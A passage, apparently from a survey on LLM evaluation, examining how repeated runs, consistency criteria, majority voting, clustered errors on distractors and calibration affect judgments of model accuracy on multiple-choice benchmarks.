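Subtracting the fourth column from the fifth gives the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs. This share is 6% for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ranking these models by agreement across runs would put GPT-3.5 Turbo far ahead of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was much more accurate and more often right in all ten runs.

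The third column confirms that pass@k overstates how well models do on multiple-choice questions. None of the five models reached the 94% expected from blind guessing over ten runs. Atil and colleagues say that many rules in the program that extracted the answers were hard-coded, so part of the variation may come from that program.

#### How the number of runs affects agreement

The total agreement rate, like pass^k, falls as the number of runs grows, since each new run may give a different answer. For the variable model, it is 33% over five runs and 11% over ten. More runs do not lower the expected pairwise agreement; they only make the estimate more precise. Any two runs of the variable model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

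In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) measure consistency by pairwise agreement across three runs at a temperature of 0.7. They say three runs are enough to detect substantial instability but not to measure it finely. A single question can score only 100% (all three answers match), 33% (one pair matches) or 0% (all three differ).

With few runs, the share of the most common answer is too high because chance alone usually makes some options appear more often than others. A model that guesses at random on six-option questions gives each option a sixth of its answers in the long run, but over five runs its most common answer has an average share of 43%. An evaluator who compared that 43% with 16.7% might wrongly conclude that the model had a preference.

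Entropy has the opposite bias, because five runs can miss options that the model would choose occasionally. The variable model's true entropy is 0.72 bits per question, but five runs would give an average of only 0.55. However, entropy also reflects how the model's other answers are distributed, which the most common answer's share does not. If the variable model spread its mistakes evenly over five distractors, its most common answer would still have an 80% share in the long run, but its entropy would rise from 0.72 to 1.19 bits.

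### Ten repetitions of two knowledge tests

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research Brazil, measured agreement between a model's answers by asking each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a rechecked selection of MMLU questions, and MedQA, which has 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers chose open models because a commercial service might store an answer and return it when asked the same question again, which would look like perfect consistency.

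A model counts as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers are the same. The table gives some of the MMLU-Redux results. Its last three columns show rounded shares of all questions.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Not consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 78% | 16% | 6% |
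| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3 | 82.6% | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.0 | 82.3% | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3 | 70.0% | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 58% | 22% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 43% | 7% | 50% |

Llama-3.3-70B at temperature 0.3 behaves almost exactly like the fixed model in the worked example. It answered 98% of the questions consistently but was consistently wrong on 18% of all questions. Mixtral was the most consistent of the three larger models but also the least accurate.

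Average accuracy changed little even when consistency changed substantially. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average accuracy fell by less than three points, but the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 79% to 50%. Its consistent answers were right more often at the higher temperature, 86% of the time compared with 73%. Weaker models did not show this improvement on MedQA. BioMistral-7B, a model with extra medical training, answered 75% of the MedQA questions consistently at temperature 0.3, but about two thirds of those answers were wrong.

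#### What nine out of ten establishes

Pinhanez and colleagues call their criterion "0.99-consistency" because they calculated that a model must choose an answer 99% of the time to be practically certain of giving it at least nine times out of ten. They consider six matches out of ten too weak a requirement and ten out of ten too strict. Passing the test does not show that a model's preference is as strong as 99%. A model that chooses an option 99% of the time will pass on nearly every question, but one that chooses it 90% of the time will still pass on about 74% of questions, and one that chooses it 80% of the time will pass on about 38%.

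The models also answered without reasoning first. The researchers prompted them to give the letter on the first line and an explanation afterwards, and in most runs cut the output after three tokens. The ten answers are therefore ten draws from the same letter probabilities, and a low temperature makes them more likely to match. Suppose a model gives one letter 80% and another 20% at a temperature of 1.0. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 raises the first letter's probability to 99% and the chance of passing the test from 38% to more than 99%, without changing the model's ranking of the options.

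Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that limited consistency is mostly a problem of small models. Their results support this for short knowledge questions that a model answers with a single letter, but not for every task. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the college mathematics questions. Its replies to those questions were never identical across the ten runs, so it was writing enough text for small differences to lead to different answers.

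### One hundred answers to each question

Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 four-option questions in GPQA Diamond, asking each model every question 100 times with each of four prompts. The temperature was zero, and neither model used extended reasoning. For each prompt, the researchers applied three separate standards for counting a question as solved, which required at least 51, at least 90 and all 100 of the model's answers to be correct.

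The researchers compared the results with a guessing baseline of 25%. With their standard prompt, GPT-4o exceeded the baseline by 21.7 points at the 51% threshold, 11.1 points at 90% and 5.1 points at 100%. The last difference was not statistically significant, so they concluded that GPT-4o did not clearly outperform random guessing when it had to be right every time.

But the 25% baseline is the expected score for one random guess per question. A guesser who chooses afresh each time has a 0.25¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 6 in 10⁶¹, of answering a four-option question correctly in all 100 runs. The baseline applies only to a guesser who picks one option at random and repeats it in every run. The table compares both kinds of guesser with the models' approximate scores.

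| Threshold | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Guesser who repeats one pick | Guesser who picks afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 | 47% | 39% | 25% | practically 0% |
| 90 of 100 | 36% | 33% | 25% | practically 0% |
| 100 of 100 | 30% | 30% | 25% | practically 0% |

At temperature zero, a model could plausibly pick an arbitrary answer and repeat it on every run. Bradley found GPT-4o doing something similar when it lacked the passage that a question was about. But a model that always guessed this way would get the same score at all three thresholds, whereas GPT-4o's score falls by about 17 points between the lowest and the highest. Its answers varied on many questions, so it was not guessing this way throughout the test.

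A rough calculation shows how much of the 30% could be luck. If a fixed guess is equally likely to land on any of the four options, there should be three wrong guesses for every right one. GPT-4o gave fewer than 51 correct answers on about 53% of the questions. Even if all of those were wrong fixed guesses, the right ones would make up about 18% of the test. GPT-4o therefore answered at least 12% of the questions correctly all 100 times for some reason other than luck.

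The weakness of the 25% baseline is clearer with the other prompts. With three of them, GPT-4o mini scored 8 to 10 points below the baseline at the strictest threshold, and these differences were statistically significant. Taken literally, this means the model did worse than guessing, even though it answered about 15 to 17% of very difficult questions correctly in all 100 runs.

The measured effect of a prompt change also depended on the threshold. When the researchers removed the instruction about how to format the answer, GPT-4o's score at the 100% threshold fell by 8.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1. At the 51% threshold, which requires only a majority of runs to be correct, neither score changed significantly. The format instruction apparently had little effect on which answer the models usually gave, but it made them give that answer more consistently.

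GPT-4o's overall scores hardly differed between two other prompts, one beginning with "Please answer" and the other with "I order you to answer". On single questions, however, its scores could differ by more than 60 percentage points, with either prompt ahead.

### BrainBench and the number of runs

Newer models also score lower when they have to answer correctly on every run. *BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) tested eight models on 100 short puzzles that people should find easy. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 meters along the shore to get a boat repaired. The models wrote free-form answers, and another model graded them.

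The paper describes ten runs per question and defines consistency as the share of questions that a model got right in all ten, which is pass^10, or reliability. However, its results table lists 300 answers per model for the 100 questions, which makes three runs per question. The category scores are also consistent with three runs. Each category has five questions, and the differences between models come in steps of 6.7 points, or one answer in 15, whereas ten runs would give steps of two points.

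The last column below shows what each model would have scored in three runs if every question had been equally hard for it, as for the variable model with 80%.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in every run | Expected if all questions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 41% |
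| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 6% |

All seven lie well above the last column, so most of their errors came from questions they tended to miss, not from occasional slips spread over the whole test. Among the newer models, Haiku 4.5 is the least like the fixed model. It ranked fourth of the eight by average accuracy but sixth by reliability. With only 100 questions, its five-point deficit to GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

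More runs make the test stricter. Some of the puzzles, such as the one about the boat, mention two alternatives. A model that picked between them at random would be right in all three runs on 12.5% of these puzzles, but in all ten runs on only 0.1%. If the models' answers varied at all after the third run, their scores over ten runs would be lower than those in the table.

### Four versions of the same simple task

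*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google DeepMind released on November 24, combines repeated runs with changes to the question. The test has 544 simple prompts, many with images. In one of these, the model must name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four related items (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

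The main score, family pass^4, requires a model to solve all four versions of a task in repeated runs. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the model must answer each version correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The other three versions keep the logic of the original but change its wording, objects or layout. A low score can therefore come from answers that vary between identical runs, from a version the model always gets wrong, or from both.

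The top five of the 18 models were right 96 to 98% of the time on single attempts and averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. They solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4, 92.4%, and was right 97.8% of the time on single attempts. The weakest model's family pass^4 was 18.6%.

A fall from about 97% to 85.8% is smaller than it would be if mistakes were independent, so the mistakes must cluster in particular families. A model with an independent 97% chance on each answer would get all 16 right in only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of families. At Astra's 97.8%, the figure would be 70%. Astra's shortfall of 7.6 points is equivalent to about ten of the 136 families.

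This clustering also matters for Rojas's warning that a model with 96 to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks because small errors add up. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls below half once a task has 23 steps. That calculation assumes errors are independent. A model whose errors cluster on certain kinds of step would do better than this on most tasks and much worse on a few.

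Kelly and colleagues accepted an original prompt, or seed, only if at least one of five models on a selection panel got it wrong in at least one of four runs. The panel's models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were older than the leaders in the final results. A prompt could meet this criterion fairly easily. If every panel model answered it with 97% accuracy, at least one of the 20 answers would be wrong 46% of the time. But the selection still removed the simple prompts that the models always get right, so the remaining prompts don't represent simple questions in general, and the top models' reliability on everyday questions should be higher than 85.8%.

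The results also provide little evidence about distractors, because the models had no options to choose from. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including 23% in which the model miscounted objects.

Faisal reports that four human raters tried each seed and averaged 90.8% on single attempts, below the top models' 96 to 98%. The final set contains only seeds that at least three of the four raters answered correctly, so the selection favored the raters over the models. The raters' average cannot be compared with the 85.8%, because that figure requires 16 correct answers in a row.

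## Does giving the same answer every time mean the answer is right?

Measuring how often a model's runs agree doesn't require an answer key, so agreement is a tempting substitute for one. Majority voting picks the most common answer, and some systems also use the level of agreement to decide whether to trust it.

### Majority voting

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting over a single model's runs. They gave the model a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, then had it answer a new question 40 times, with enough randomness for the reasoning to differ between runs. They then took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning.

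The method relies on correct lines of reasoning agreeing more often than incorrect ones. Valid solutions to a problem all end at the same answer, whereas mistakes can lead to many different answers. Wang and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis, and their results supported it. Compared with a single answer at temperature zero, voting raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems without options. Its multiple-choice scores rose from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA (algebra), from 85.2% to 88.7% on the harder part of ARC and from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. Voting can still help much stronger models. In Ku's LSAT experiment, it corrected about half of the five strongest models' first-run errors.

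Repeated runs are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when the question is multiple choice. In an open-ended problem, an arithmetic slip can produce almost any number, but a wrong answer to a four-option question must be one of three distractors. Test-makers often write one of these to match a common mistake.

### When a distractor gets more votes than the key

Suppose two models each choose the correct answer to a four-option question 40% of the time. One model chooses each wrong option 20% of the time. The other chooses one wrong option 45% of the time and the remaining two 7.5% each. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right, with ties broken at random.

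| Runs in the vote | Errors spread evenly | One distractor takes 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 51% | 43% |
| 25 | 80% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 29% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 4% |

As the number of runs grows, each option's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of choosing it, so the most probable option wins. Both columns have the same number of errors, but the errors are spread differently across the wrong options. The outcome of the vote depends on the gap between the key and the most probable wrong option, which *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls the vote margin. Here the margin is plus 20 points for one model and minus 5 for the other.

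A small margin between answers takes many runs to show. With five runs, voting slightly helps even the model with the popular distractor, because it filters out the occasional votes for the two unpopular distractors. Going from five runs to 100 would lower accuracy from 43% to 29%, so an evaluator who tried only five might wrongly conclude that voting works for this question and that 100 runs would work better.

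*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that if a model's most probable answer is wrong but it can still give the correct one, more runs push voting accuracy towards zero while pass@k, the chance that at least one run is correct, rises towards 100%. In the example, 25 runs would almost certainly include the correct answer at least once, but voting would usually select a wrong one.

Knowing which runs were right is therefore not enough to work out how well voting would do. In *Which Answers Agree*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) give an example in which an evaluator draws nine answers at random from 20 stored answers, eight of them correct, and takes a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 wrong answers are the same and 97.8% of the time if they are all different, and they prove that these are the worst and best cases.

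A four-option question has only three distractors, so in the best case the 12 wrong votes split four to each, and the same calculation gives 70.3%. The range is narrower but still wide, so evaluators who want to study voting need to record which option each run chose as well as whether it was correct.

### How often real errors cluster

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured clustering directly by calculating how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Two Qwen3 models each answered every question eight times with a long chain of reasoning and eight times without, so Althoubi could compare the two modes within the same model. The last column shows the match rate expected if errors were spread evenly over the distractors.

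| Test and model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 33% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 61% | 74% | 33% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 60% | 75% | 11% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 59% | 77% | 11% |

Errors clustered strongly in both modes, and more with reasoning. The reasoning mode made fewer errors, so the remaining ones might come from harder questions. Althoubi checked this by using only questions that both modes answered wrong at least twice. Reasoning still increased clustering in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

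Reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which clustering can make the vote wrong. Across five tests, the average share of questions that the model answered correctly less than half the time fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, voting over eight runs removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

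Voting across repeated runs can raise a model's average score while lowering its chance of a correct answer on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. If a model chooses the correct answer to a question 20% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by up to 20 percentage points. If the correct answer is instead the most common choice, at 45%, voting can raise accuracy by up to 55 points. The average can therefore rise when a few large gains outweigh many smaller losses.

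Most of the agreement on wrong options seems to come from a stable preference for a particular distractor. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated such preferences from some sets of runs and used them to simulate independent answers. On GPQA Diamond, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement in cases where the majority answer of a GPT-4.1 model was wrong. On AIME, which has no options, it reproduced 59 to 78%. For five open models it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both tests, so the difference between the formats may not hold across models.

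### Consistent errors in finance exams

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how many of a model's errors look reliable. The title refers to models that grade other models' work, but in the experiment GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered finance questions themselves, 200 from each of four sets. Three sets were multiple-choice professional exams, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculating a number from financial tables.

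The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, with three versions of each alteration. Some alterations were superficial, such as a new option order, new labels, a paraphrase or a translation. Others added irrelevant text, reworded the distractors or reversed the meaning of the question. The consistency score compares the answer to the original with the answers to the three altered versions. It is 1 if all four answers agree and 0 if all four differ, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as high. These are the results for all 23,170 combinations of question, alteration and set-up:

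| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistent answers were right 94.2% of the time, and inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong. But Zhang and colleagues emphasize that 60% of the errors (1,213 of 2,014) had high consistency, so a system that trusted every consistent answer would have missed them. Consistent answers account for most of the errors because they make up about 90% of all answers.

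Consistent errors were a less severe problem on multiple choice. Of the 1,687 errors on the three exams, 942 (56%) came with high consistency, compared with 271 of 327 (83%) on FinQA.

Two of the study's other findings are less informative about multiple choice than they seem. Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of the consistent errors show "complete answer collapse", in which the model gave an identical wrong answer every time. But their formula gives a score of 0.59 when three of four answers agree, so only complete agreement can reach 0.8. The number of complete collapses is also 942, so the 77.7% appears to be only the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice exams. The gap between 0.59 and 1 also helps explain why the results hardly changed when the researchers moved the threshold between 0.6 and 1.

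The errors are also not independent. They come from at most 800 questions, each of which can appear in many combinations, so one wrong answer key could add dozens of consistent "errors". The two models shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times as many as expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Zhang and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on a second model to check the first. Wrong answer keys or questions that are hard for every model would produce the same pattern.

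### Reasoning makes the chosen letter look more certain

An evaluator with only one run may use the probability of the chosen letter to measure confidence. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested how reasoning affects this probability. Seven models answered the questions in MMLU's 57 subjects twice, once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy, but it also raised the average probability of the chosen letter for every model, and raised it more when the answer was wrong.

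Greater confidence is justified if accuracy rises with it. To compare the two, Fu and colleagues used the expected calibration error, which groups answers by the probability the model gave them and averages the gap between that probability and the share of answers in each group that are right. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. The table gives some of their results in percentage points. The last two columns cover only questions on which the model chose the same option both times.

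| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Direct, same option | With reasoning, same option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 28 | 6 | 21 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 23 | 24 | 17 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

Across all questions, calibration got worse for five of the seven models and better for the two from OpenAI. On questions where a model chose the same option in both conditions, calibration got worse for all seven. Accuracy on those questions is identical in the two conditions, so the change can only come from the probabilities.

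These figures do not measure agreement between runs, because the model's reasoning has usually settled the choice before it writes its letter. Suppose 60% of a model's lines of reasoning on the ice-cube question end with an empty pan and 40% end with 20 cubes. After either one, the model might give the matching letter a probability of 99%. A single run would then suggest near certainty, even though repeated runs would split 60 to 40.

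In Bahuguna's tests of Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next most probable letter, even in runs that disagreed with the model's majority answer. Repeated runs can therefore show uncertainty that the letter's probability does not, but only if the reasoning varies enough between runs to produce different answers.

Reasoning can improve the confidence that models state, even if it makes other kinds of confidence worse. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. A model that considers alternatives and backtracks can apparently use those steps when it states how sure it is, even if the probability of its final letter is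 close to 100%.

### Can agreement decide when to abstain?

Wang and colleagues had already noticed that agreement between runs correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. A system could then withhold its answer unless, say, at least 80% of its runs agreed.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (Ding, 2026) examined this idea using 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a university course. They asked GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was weaker on GPQA Diamond (0.20 to 0.38) than on AIME. The table shows what an 80% rule would achieve on GPQA Diamond.

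| Model | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong in all cases | Wrong in those with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

Abstaining helped GPT-4.1 mini considerably. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer across runs most often, but withholding nearly a quarter of its answers would have lowered its error rate by only four percentage points. Because the course participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, Ding repeated part of the experiment with known versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

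Newer models did better in a small follow-up with 48 questions and ten runs per question. When at least 80% of the runs agreed, the majority answer was wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. On the finance exams, which were easier for the models tested, answering only when all versions agreed would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but about two thirds of the withheld answers would have been right.

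#### Lucky guesses and temperature

Multiple choice limits how well any confidence signal can work, because the signal can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Althoubi calculates this limit for the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA Diamond, and the correction for guessing implies that it answered 18.1% of the questions without guessing and that about half of its correct answers were luck. In that case, no signal could score above 0.735. Agreement between repeated runs scored 0.605, which is poor but closer to the possible maximum than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

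Agreement between runs was the strongest signal that Althoubi compared, and adding five others improved results only on the test used to combine them, if at all. Giving more weight to confident runs did not significantly improve majority voting in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

A model that gives the same answer in 80% of runs does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being right, because lowering the temperature raises agreement even when accuracy stays the same. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) addresses this by choosing the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few examples with known answers. Five examples were enough to bring calibration close to the best found in the study, although the best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across models. The task was to name a secret word in free text, so a multiple-choice test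 with strong distractors might need more examples. Matching the averages also would not identify the questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Agreement between runs is more dependable for saving computation than for showing that an answer is right. Ding simulated a rule that stops running the model once enough answers agree, which used 60% fewer runs with no increase in errors. Bahuguna's version started with eight runs and continued to 64 only if fewer than 75% of them agreed. It needed 63% of the full 64 runs for Qwen and 71% for Llama, and accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points. If a model strongly prefers one answer, eight runs usually reveal it, whether or not that answer is right.

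#### Asking other models

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, checking whether its answers agree cannot reveal the error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that stayed the same in 15 further runs, using two sets of general-knowledge and science questions without answer options. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but these consistent errors did not become rarer. A detector based on agreement did about as well as chance at telling the consistent errors from correct answers, which is expected because the researchers had selected errors with perfect agreement.

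A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Two models are more likely to make the same mistake when they choose from a short list of options. Ding found 15 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The models chose the same distractor on ten of them, about twice as many as their general letter preferences would produce.

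Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used panels of models from different developers. All the models on a panel gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the questions in MATH-500, 3.0% in GPQA Diamond and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro figure to the answer options, which force wrong answers to coincide. But the panel's most common answer was right on only 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B scored 65.2% in the experiment by Jo and colleagues. Faults in reading or grading the answers could explain part of that gap, and they would also create apparent unanimous errors.

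### What a unanimous error may mean

Unanimous errors are common enough to investigate. In the IBM study, Llama-3.3-70B was consistently wrong on 18% of the MMLU-Redux questions at a low temperature. After an evaluator confirms that the grading program read the written replies correctly, four main explanations remain, and two checks can distinguish between them.

| Explanation | When the options change places | Experts who have not seen the key |
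|---|---|---|
| Position habit | The model switches to different content | Choose the key |
| Wrongly marked key | The model keeps its answer | Agree with the model |
| Ambiguous item | The model usually keeps its answer | Disagree, or accept more than one option |
| Shared misconception | The model keeps its answer | Choose the key |

Reordering the options is the easier check, so it makes sense to do it first. Ding tested 48 GPQA questions, with 50 runs in the original order and 50 in each of two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Much of the agreement between runs in the original order therefore depended on the options' positions. But 136 of the consistent errors in the finance study remained after reordering, so a preference for certain positions cannot explain them.

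More runs or more models cannot show whether a repeated "error" comes from a misconception or a wrong key. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were marked wrong on six of the 46 GPQA questions that Ding gave to both families, and on one of them all four chose D although the key was B. Such agreement could reflect a shared mistake or a faulty item, and Bradley's review of MMLU-Pro shows that near-unanimous "errors" often come from faulty items. Only someone who works out the answer independently can decide which it is. Experts who do this should not see the key or the models' choice beforehand, because either could sway them. They should also judge each option separately, since an expert who must pick one may not mention that a second is defensible. If the experts might share the misconception, the evaluator needs a derivation or a reliable source instead of their votes.

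Suppose a model answers 20 to the ice-cube question in every run. If it still answers 20 after the options are reordered, position is not the reason. If several people independently answer 0 and reject the other options, the answer key is correct and the question is clear. If both hold, the model has a real misconception, or at least tends to treat the story as an arithmetic problem.
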